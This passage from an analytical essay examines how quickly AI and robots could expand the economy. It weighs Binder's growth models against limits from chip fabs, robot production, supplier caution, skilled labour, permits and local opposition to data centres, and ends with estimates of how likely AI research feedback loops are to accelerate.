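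Binder then adds the cost of replacing people. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The AI that controls the robot runs in a data centre. Binder relies on an estimate that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion calculations per second, although the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the building, could replace about 130 workers, since each worker works only 2,000 hours a year.

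The table gives the doubling time in months as he adds each cost, for three ways of running the factories.

| What the model includes | Today's hours | Wartime-style round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
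| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Longer delays would change the table's results less than one might expect. The delays in the table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which may seem short compared with the lead times for fabs and mines. If buildings tied up capital for two years on average, the round-the-clock economy would still double in about 17 months, before the extra mining costs. A building ties up capital for roughly half its construction time, so a two-year average means every structure in the economy would take four years to build.

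*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that making robots and compute ten times as expensive would lengthen the economy's doubling time, with round-the-clock shifts, from 11 months to 18. The economy would still grow far faster than any does now. But the cost of machine workers matters more than Binder suggests in his August article, where he writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

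### Getting there from today's economy

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today, and construction would make up 20%, compared with 5%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Growth would start more slowly in the United States because it has too many shops, homes and offices for this mix and too few machine-tool factories.

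Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model in which investors build an automated sector alongside the existing economy:

K′ = gK + sY

K is the capital of the automated sector, which starts at zero, and K′ is how fast it grows. The sector reinvests everything it makes, which gives gK. The existing economy produces Y a year and puts a share s of that into the new sector. If Y stays constant, the solution is:

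K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If it takes κ (kappa) dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated sector produces K/κ. Total output has doubled when this equals Y, so K must reach κY. Substituting that into the solution gives e^(gt) = 1 + gκ/s, and the first doubling takes:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

About 13% of US output now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as the most that investors could divert. With s = 0.13, a growth rate of 0.6 a year and a capital-to-output ratio κ of 3, roughly that of the US, the first doubling takes T = ln(14.8)/0.6, or 4.5 years. Binder's own estimate is about five years. The second doubling takes another 1.8 years, because the automated sector is by then as large as the old economy.

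The share invested has little effect on the time to the first doubling. Raising it from 13% to 26% shortens that time by only a year, to 3.4 years, and even with 0.1% of output, the formula gives 12.5 years. The growth rate matters much more, and halving it to 0.3 lengthens the first doubling to 6.9 years. But the 13% includes money that now replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If investors diverted all of it, those in the old economy would gradually wear out without being replaced, so a realistic share is smaller.

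Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest growth path that never lets consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start out so small. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries because power stations need a great deal of capital and the economy already uses a lot of power. Binder therefore treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

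| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock shifts, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Today's hours, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Round-the-clock shifts, half-year delays, at most 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Round-the-clock shifts, one-year delays, at most 30% of output invested | 6.7 | more than 10 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses contain little that a factory can use.

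Past booms make Binder's first doubling look achievable. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, notes that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, and that South Korea's physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak. At China's pace, electricity production doubles in 5.2 years. Binder's first doubling needs somewhat faster growth, at 15–19% a year. His second takes about 2.3 years, which requires growth of 35% a year, far faster than in either boom. The case for an industrial explosion therefore depends mostly on growth after the first doubling, when robots would have to do most of the building.

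### How well the assumptions hold

Nearly all of Binder's argument follows from his assumption of full automation. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines, because such jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery. He concludes that poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does. These examples are reasonable evidence for tasks that people already do remotely, but weaker evidence for tasks that depend on touch or that a robot must do cheaply thousands of times a day without breaking down.

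He also argues that output could still grow a great deal if a few tasks can't be automated. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. But this works only if they can learn the remaining task quickly. The few hundred people who make mirrors for EUV machines have skills that take years to acquire, so former truck drivers could not soon join them. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

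The estimate is probably too slow because it assumes 2017 methods, which industry designed for expensive human workers. Automated firms would not need offices, and they could choose cheap machines that wear out sooner, since the economy would far outgrow a 30-year machine early in its life. They could also return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Binder calculates that the US economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with machinery. When he allows for such changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Much of that reduction depends on guesses about how cheaply firms could build machines.

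Energy limits would lengthen the doubling time. The 2017 economy relied heavily on fossil fuels, and oil would run short after about two doublings. An economy powered by solar panels would double in about 18 months instead of 11, even with only four hours of battery storage, which is too little to get through a night.

The tables also measure industries in dollars, which hides differences between products. In the 71-industry model, machinery is a single industry, so a dollar's worth of capacity to build tractors counts the same as a dollar's worth of capacity to build lithography machines. Even the 398-industry version uses capital figures for about 70 broad groups, so it assigns chipmaking the same capital needs as electronics in general, a group that includes many firms without a fab. If production of one small product in a broad industry is much harder to expand than the rest, the model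 cannot show it.

Production of complex equipment may be easier to expand than you would expect from its price. The essay on broad automation gives the example of a hospital MRI scanner, which can cost more than $1 million, mainly because a few specialists design and build each part in small numbers. If AI did that skilled work almost for free, much of the cost could disappear. An EUV machine has a similar mix of costs, but its mirrors would still need polishing.

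### Whether leading-edge chips would hold back the rest

When Binder published the first part of his series, a reader objected that advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The reader doubted that more spending could overcome the chip industry's complexity and long lead times. A chip shortage might appear only after several doublings. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand, but production of older kinds of chips might not be.

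Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories at once. He also admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his data.

His point about building more factories is correct, but chipmakers would have to start building far ahead of demand. Suppose the economy and its demand for chips double every year, and a fab takes 54 months from decision to full production. Demand will be about 23 times as large when the fab is ready, so chipmakers must already have 22 times their existing capacity under construction. If AI cut the time to 30 months, they would still need nearly five times their existing capacity under construction. A rich economy could afford this, but the equipment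 makers would first have to expand by similar amounts, and ASML currently plans to expand by about 30% a year.

Whether chips limit a robot build-out depends on how much compute each robot needs. Binder's eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers. On those figures, the roughly 20 gigawatts of data centres that the United States is adding in 2026 could run enough AI to replace more than 200 million workers, so chips would not limit the first few years of a build-out. If AI needed 1,000 times as much compute per worker, the same data centres could run enough to replace only about 200,000. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

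Even if he is right about the economy as a whole, AI compute could lag behind. Robots with fairly ordinary chips can pour concrete, lay cables and assemble other robots. Machines that build homes, mines and power stations could double in number every year while the supply of EUV machines grew much more slowly. An industrial explosion would eventually relieve that shortage by providing the workers and buildings that ASML and its suppliers need, but advanced fabs could be among the last things to speed up.

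### What wars show about rapid production

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) studies how quickly manufacturers could make robots if robots suddenly became very useful. It looks at cases where a war or another shock sharply increased demand. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after each shock.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio |
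|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

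They treat a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 as typical of the most comparable cases. Output of four-legged robots now doubles every ten months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. A similar shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, and output would double every five to eight months. Output of drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, whose industries are older and grow more slowly, would double every 10–16 months.

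Those rates are as fast as growth in Binder's automated economy, and people achieved comparable rates without AI. But wartime governments got much of the growth by converting existing plants. Car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft, so output of those weapons could multiply without the whole economy growing as fast. Carmakers can switch to humanoid robots in the same way, since the parts are similar, but nobody has a spare factory that could switch to making EUV machines. For an industry that has to start almost from nothing, synthetic rubber is a closer comparison. That industry took four years to build, even with large sums of government money and wartime urgency.

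Denain and Rivière also check which parts would run out. The scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A simple humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 16,000 made in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each. Reducer production is much easier to expand than advanced chip production, because it requires tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and doesn't need cleanrooms.

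New factories take 6–9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an existing American car plant can switch to making humanoids in 6–10 months. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5–10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. These estimates assume that people manage and staff the factories, so AI planners and robot builders could speed up production further, mostly after the first waves of robots were at work.

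Ten million capable humanoids working around the clock could do as much work as about 40 million people, roughly twice the combined workforce of US manufacturing and construction. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation, broadly in line with Epoch AI's range. If the robots were good enough, their number would therefore probably not be the main limit in the 2030s.

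### Robots at work in late 2026

Today's robots are far from building more of themselves. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9% in a year, a rate that would double the number in about eight years. Nearly all of them are fixed arms and similar machines that repeat set tasks. Factories worldwide have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Singapore, which ranks second by this measure, has one for every 11 or 12.

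Humanoids are still rare. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's count of 7,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's count is higher, at 16,000, partly because it includes consumer models. Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen humanoids per plant. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids that attract attention, and notes that Boston Dynamics has shelved its plan to go public.

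Output is nevertheless rising fast. According to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*, the Chinese company AgiBot made about 5,000 robots in the three months to late March 2026, nearly as many as it shipped in all of 2025. In *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026), another Chinese company reports that its total output of consumer robots doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks. That doubling overstates the growth, because a factory making a constant 5,000 robots a fortnight would also achieve it, but would then need four weeks to double its total again and eight weeks for the doubling after that.

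Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in California, in part of a factory that used to build two of its car models. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Elon Musk wants to reach 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. The world's current output of planetary reducers could supply only half that many simple humanoids, and Optimus has far more complex hands than those have. Musk told investors that growth would be slow at first and that reliability was still a central obstacle. This year's robots will stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection.

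The longest factory trial with published data ran for 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where humanoids from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 working hours. That pace, about 72 parts an hour, is useful for a single repetitive task. At that rate, a robot that failed once in every 1,000 parts would need help about every 14 hours.

Binder's six-week payback assumes that a robot works all 8,760 hours of the year. Even if a single robot had done all the work at BMW, it would have averaged about 1,360 hours a year. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot working those hours would take nearly nine months to pay for itself, and a $100,000 robot would take about two and a half years, not counting the cost of people to supervise or repair it.

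## Investment decisions, skilled workers and permission to build

Even with plenty of robots, a factory can be built only after someone agrees to pay for it and the authorities approve it. Until robots can do the work, it also needs trained people. These delays come from organisations rather than physical limits, so some could be much shorter.

### Why suppliers build less than their customers want

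Memory makers lost money in 2023 and, according to Patel, went three to four years without building new fabs. In 2024, his firm argued that AI models that reason at length would need far more memory. Memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and the manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. New fabs take two years to build, so they will add little before late 2027 or 2028. If the manufacturers had acted on the forecast, the fabs would have opened 15–18 months sooner. Hesitation accounts for about 40% of the wait, though the need for new fabs is easier to see in hindsight.

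The effects of caution also compound along the supply chain. In Patel's shorthand, AI companies need X, Nvidia plans for X − 1, and its suppliers plan for even less, in some cases half. If four successive companies each plan for 10% less than their customer wants, the last one builds 66% of what the AI companies need.

Such estimates can change quickly. By July 2026, the number of machines TSMC needed to buy to meet that year's demand had risen to 1.9 times its estimate from the end of 2025, its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said in udn's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026). TSMC used to build four or five fabs at a time and is now working on nearly 20. But its planned capital spending for the year rose only about 15%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026). One possible reason is that TSMC will receive and pay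 for many of the machines after 2026.

Some caution makes sense. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) warns that companies may over-order to get ahead of the shortage and leave equipment makers with heavy losses if AI demand slows. A standard model from economics, the newsvendor model, shows how much capacity a supplier should build before it knows what demand will be. Its average profit is highest when

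probability that demand is no higher than capacity = P / (P + L)

where P is the profit on a unit of capacity that it uses and L is the loss on a unit that stands idle. The examples below assume that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.

| Expected range of demand | Loss on an idle unit, relative to the profit on a used one | Best capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 60–140 | 3 times | 80 |
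| 90–110 | 3 times | 95 |
| 60–140 | equal | 100 |
| 60–140 | one-third | 120 |

A better forecast removes most of the shortfall in this example. Higher profits can remove more of it, because they make spare capacity worth building.

Better AI forecasts would help only if suppliers believed them. Patel says suppliers keep telling his firm that its forecasts are too high, and that when the forecasts prove right, they say the same about next year's. A forecast from an AI company that wants more chips would be even less persuasive. Future demand also depends on investors, whose mood AI may not predict well.

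A binding order is more convincing because it moves the risk to the customer. Nvidia secured most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity partly by placing orders it could not cancel before Google or Amazon did. When Google later asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Most of OpenAI's compute contracts run for five years. But according to Patel, cloud companies refused for about four months to sign with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, and changed their minds after it raised money. Anthropic committed to less compute because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew more slowly than expected.

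Higher profits from AI would make such orders easier to finance, but the money does not reach every supplier equally. Memory makers have tripled their prices and started building. ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their performance improved, so a shortage of EUV machines does little to increase its profit on each one. Patel suggests that someone could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines in two years. This would at least signal demand, but he doubts that ASML would agree. ASML has since raised its production plans in response to ordinary orders.

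### Workers who take weeks to train and workers who take years

Even with enough money, companies cannot immediately hire the people to build nearly 20 fabs at once. TSMC also has trouble finding skilled construction workers, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*. Data centres compete for many of the same trades. The Abilene site's peak workforce is 5,000 people for 1.2 gigawatts. At that ratio, the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027 would need almost 160,000 people if every site reached its peak at the same time. The country has about 800,000 electricians, and an apprenticeship takes four to five years. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple, which would attract people from other countries and trades.

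Estimates of the technician shortage in US fabs vary widely. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected in *Chipping Away* (2023) that 67,000 of the 115,000 new chip jobs expected by 2030 could go unfilled, and that about 26,000 of those unfilled jobs would be for technicians. The Samsung engineer who estimated AI's effect on fabs cites a McKinsey figure of 90,000 missing technicians but does not consider this a serious constraint, because an entry-level course takes 8–10 weeks and a full qualification about two years. A company could therefore train most of its technicians while it builds the fab, and AI could help by improving the courses.

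Experience takes longer to acquire. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install its machines. It sent technicians from Taiwan, and production began in late 2024. Sending technicians works only while another site can spare them, which is harder with nearly 20 fabs under way.

The hardest skills to replace are ones that nobody has written down, such as those of process engineers at TSMC and the few hundred people at Zeiss who work on EUV mirrors. Elon Musk wants to build a fab that processes a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge built up over many years. An AI system can learn such skills only if someone records what the experts see and do, or if it can practise on real equipment.

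There is good evidence that AI can pass on unwritten skills in office work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an AI system trained on past conversations. The system raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for new and low-skilled agents, but did little for the most skilled. It had evidently learned some of what the best agents did. However, the company already had a written record of every conversation, while a fab technician's skill may lie in knowing how a part feels when it is seated correctly. The gain in a fab could therefore be much smaller, and comparable trials with fab technicians are hard to find.

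### Permits, product tests and trade controls

A large data centre usually needs overlapping approvals. Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers* lists federal rules on air, water and endangered species, state permits for water use and waste, and local zoning, building and noise permits. The White House's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) covers, among others, projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It directs agencies to exempt more of these projects from environmental review and to make federal land available, but leaves zoning to local governments.

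AI can draft the studies and check applications for gaps, much as it does for nuclear licences. It has less effect on the waiting periods, hearings and lawsuits that follow. Micron announced a giant memory factory in New York State in October 2022 and broke ground 39 months later, in January 2026. The environmental review took up much of that time, but regulation did not cause all of the delay, since memory makers had little reason to hurry in 2023.

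Some approvals require a physical test. Under JESD47, a standard from the chip industry body JEDEC, a manufacturer typically runs 77 chips from each of three batches at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and none may fail. Heat makes chips age faster. With a commonly assumed activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the speed-up over normal use at 55 °C (328 kelvin) is

e^[(0.7/k) × (1/328 − 1/398)] ≈ 78

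where k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Six weeks of testing therefore stands in for about nine years of use, or less for AI chips, which run hotter. AI can analyse the results at once, but the test will still take six weeks unless customers accept weaker evidence that the chips will last. Removing it would save roughly a tenth of the 13 months between the finished design of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and its planned deployment.

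Trade controls are political decisions. AI might help companies find substitutes for restricted goods, but only a government can grant an export licence. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and Patel says all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre production relies on ASML's older machines. As long as ASML can sell every EUV machine it makes, the ban affects where companies make advanced chips more than how many they make. Nvidia also depends on China for many of its systems' circuit boards, so a Chinese export ban could delay finished AI servers even if there were enough chips.

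### The votes against data centres

Many American communities now oppose data centres. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The main concerns were electricity bills, water and pollution. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of the overall vote went against data centres, and cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. If that estimate is even roughly right, richer AI companies could not win these votes just by spending more on advertising.

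The immediate effect on AI is small. Many measures are temporary or apply only to projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* estimates that the measures directly affect 1.6–1.9 gigawatts among projects of known size. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes an October audit by SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 300 earlier bans and pauses would probably delay 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the capacity due in 2027.

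Most bans don't stop the projects they were aimed at because they block only new applications. Projects that already have permits can continue, and a six-month pause may end before a developer needs the next approval. Other bans don't cover the land where projects are planned. Michigan's 45 local moratoriums affect almost no planned projects, and a moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, didn't apply to one site because the city had removed the land from its boundaries.

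However, opposition has stopped some projects. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that 16 US data centres were cancelled after local opposition in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of them, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects represented $64 billion of planned investment, which would pay for little more than one gigawatt at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt.

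A broader count by the monitoring project Data Center Watch, which includes delays, has not risen steadily. It fell from 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (PYMNTS, *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*) to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026).

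State governments could do far more to slow construction. Cleanview counts nine states whose current or newly elected governor has imposed or promised a pause. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the national total of about 387 gigawatts. Building that total would take roughly ten years at the pace expected for 2027, so developers would not have built most of it soon anyway. Another 56.7 gigawatts are already under construction nationwide and are less exposed to a pause. The new governors have promised pauses that last only until new rules are in place, and several must negotiate with legislatures that the other party controls.

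Texas matters most because it has 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity. In March, Patel advised builders who wanted to avoid red tape to go there. In August, the state's governor began pausing grid approvals and state permits, and his elected successor wants to go further. About 45 gigawatts of the planned capacity include on-site gas plants, which need air permits, so the pause also threatens this way of avoiding the wait for a grid connection.

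AI could address some of the objections. Software that lowers a data centre's demand at peak times can reduce the need for new power lines, and AI companies can afford the lines they do need. But residents who dislike the noise or distrust the companies may still vote no, and AI makes it easier for them to study an application and write objections.

### How some builders moved faster

The quickest large projects had help that had little to do with better planning.

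| Project | Time | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus data centre, Memphis | 122 days | An unused appliance factory with gas, water and grid power nearby |
| Tesla's car factory, Shanghai | Under 12 months from groundbreaking to first deliveries | Fast permits and strong support from the city |
| TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan | 22 months from the start of construction to opening | Round-the-clock shifts and a large government subsidy |

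TSMC's Kumamoto fab began volume production about 2 years and 8 months after construction started, compared with roughly 3.5 years for its first Arizona fab. Since TSMC built both, the gap suggests that workers and working hours matter a lot. But Kumamoto makes older kinds of chips without EUV machines, which accounts for some of the difference.

Other builders saved time by avoiding the usual approvals. Aurora, Illinois, had no zoning category for data centres and for years approved them as warehouses, without public hearings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that xAI powered Colossus 2 with 59 gas turbines that had no permits. The federal government approved the first AI data centre on public land in June 2026 by amending an existing right-of-way, with no new environmental review or public comment. Groetzinger,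 writing for a conservation group in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (2026), questions whether this was legal.

Such shortcuts work best before many people use them. Aurora and other cities are now rewriting their zoning codes, and opponents now cite the pollution from xAI's turbines as one of their main examples. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) reviews more than 700 policies and finds a sharp turn from tax breaks to restrictions in 2025–2026.

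### Do institutions adapt too slowly for AI to matter?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes separate speed limits on inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that their argument holds even if AI becomes able to improve itself, because many of the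 limits on its power lie outside AI systems.

The usual reply is that those who delay lose out to competitors. Two North Carolina legislators, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, argue that a data centre their state refuses "gets built somewhere else", perhaps in Virginia or overseas. On this view, a single slow institution has little effect on the total amount built, and the places and companies that adapt first grow fastest.

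Competition has worked this way for data centres so far. Developers can build them almost anywhere with power, and SemiAnalysis's forecast of US construction hardly changed over the year in which hundreds of communities passed bans. Developers can also split projects across smaller sites. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts, though they would need about 40 of those to replace one gigawatt campus. But moving becomes harder when many places refuse at once, and refusals have spread fast. Institutions that adapt slowly to a new technology can apparently still restrict it within weeks. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that banned data centres before anyone had proposed one, including an Arkansas county whose ban lasts through 2031.

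Competition is much weaker among chip suppliers. Rißka reports in *Chipfertiger können Nachfrage für AI auf Jahre nicht stillen* that TSMC expects to fall short of demand for years, that Samsung failed to expand in time, and that Intel postponed its expansion. TSMC could therefore be cautious without losing many customers to a rival, and ASML has no rival that could take its customers.

Even there, the delays in these examples last about one to four years rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about how the whole economy adopts AI, which involves millions of organisations. The supply of AI chips depends on far fewer companies, and their customers are rich and impatient. A delay of 18 months still matters, because the compute sold each quarter now quadruples in that time.

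The most serious challenge to ASML may come from China. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own EUV machines, and it has the engineers and the money to try. Patel expects it to have working machines by 2030, but not to be making many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. AI could help Chinese engineers with the design, but they would still have to build and run the machines to learn how to make them reliable.

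## How forecasts combine the inputs

Delays of one to four years at chip suppliers set the pace of AI progress if it has to wait for new hardware, but they hardly matter if most progress comes from better software on existing chips. Forecasters combine hardware and software in *effective compute*, the number of calculations performed multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halved every 9–16 months. At that rate, better software alone doubles effective compute about once a year.

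The table uses this rate to calculate how many years a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute would take.

| Yearly growth of AI compute | Years, with software at its usual pace | Years, with software improving five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.7-fold, once AI can take no more wafers from other products | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| 2.5-fold, the present rate | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 4-fold, if AI cut the doubling time to six months | 5.5 | 2.4 |

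With software improving at its usual pace, 4-fold growth shortens the forecast by nearly four years compared with 1.7-fold growth, but with fast software it shortens it by only six months. The last column assumes that software can improve that fast whatever happens to compute, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether it can. If automated researchers need many more chips for experiments, progress will take longer than the 3.3 years in the top row.

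### When a feedback loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research on AI. Each doubling of the total research ever done takes twice as much research as the previous doubling. If the AI researchers become more than twice as productive from one doubling to the next, they finish each doubling faster than the last. Progress therefore accelerates when each doubling of the inputs more than doubles the output.

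Let r be the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles once. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a formula for the pace that follows:

length of each doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. At r = 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress soon becomes very slow. An r slightly above 1 has a modest effect. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes 38 months at r = 1.2, compared with 60 months at r = 1.

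A delay slows the loop even when r is well above 1. In the next example r is 2, the research for the first doubling takes 12 months, and each improvement must be in use before work on the next can start. The example uses two delays, one for training a new model and one for building a fab's cleanroom.

| | No delay | 3-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 15 months | 36 months |
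| Third doubling | 6 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 27 months |
| All five doublings | 2.8 years | 4.1 years | 12.8 years |

Research speeds up equally in all three columns, but with a 24-month delay, every doubling takes at least 24 months, however good the researchers become.

That is too pessimistic for factories, because each factory can build far more than one replacement. If every generation took 24 months and had ten times the capacity of the last, capacity would double about every seven months. The delay limits how many generations fit into a decade, and money and labour determine the size of each. AI might also shorten the delay, though not by much at first, going by the earlier estimate that a fab's delay would fall from 54 months to 30 at best.

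Software has delays of this kind too. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of automated researchers could take a long time to set off runaway progress, because they cannot do all the work in parallel.

### Forethought's chances of acceleration

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* applies the condition to each of three feedback loops. Software alone could drive a *software intelligence explosion*. An *AI-technology* explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a *full-stack* explosion needs AI and robots to build the fabs as well. The chances below assume that AI already does all the work in the relevant loops. Room for growth is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

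| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth from this loop | Combined room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | 5 | 23 |

The quality of the evidence behind these probabilities varies widely. For software, Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimates for several fields of AI, in which r ranges from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden adjusted such figures to account for other kinds of progress and for AI adding only cognitive labour. They estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would soon fade at the low end of that range and accelerate sharply at the high end, so a probability of 50% reasonably reflects the uncertainty.

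The chip-technology figure is based on the best historical record, but getting from that record to 65% requires a judgement about how much of the past return would remain if only cognitive labour grew.

The 80% for chip production comes from the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which puts r at 1. Any improvement in the robots' design raises r further. Scarce raw materials would lower it unless innovation makes up for the scarcity, as Forethought expects. The argument is sound once robots can do every job in the supply chain, but it doesn't include an estimate of when they will.

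If the software and chip-technology loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one accelerated would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%. Two loops that are each slightly too weak might also accelerate together, which would raise the figure further. Forethought's lower estimate of 75% implies, though Forethought does not say so, that the two are likely to fail for the same reasons. That seems right, since a shortage of experiments would hurt both.

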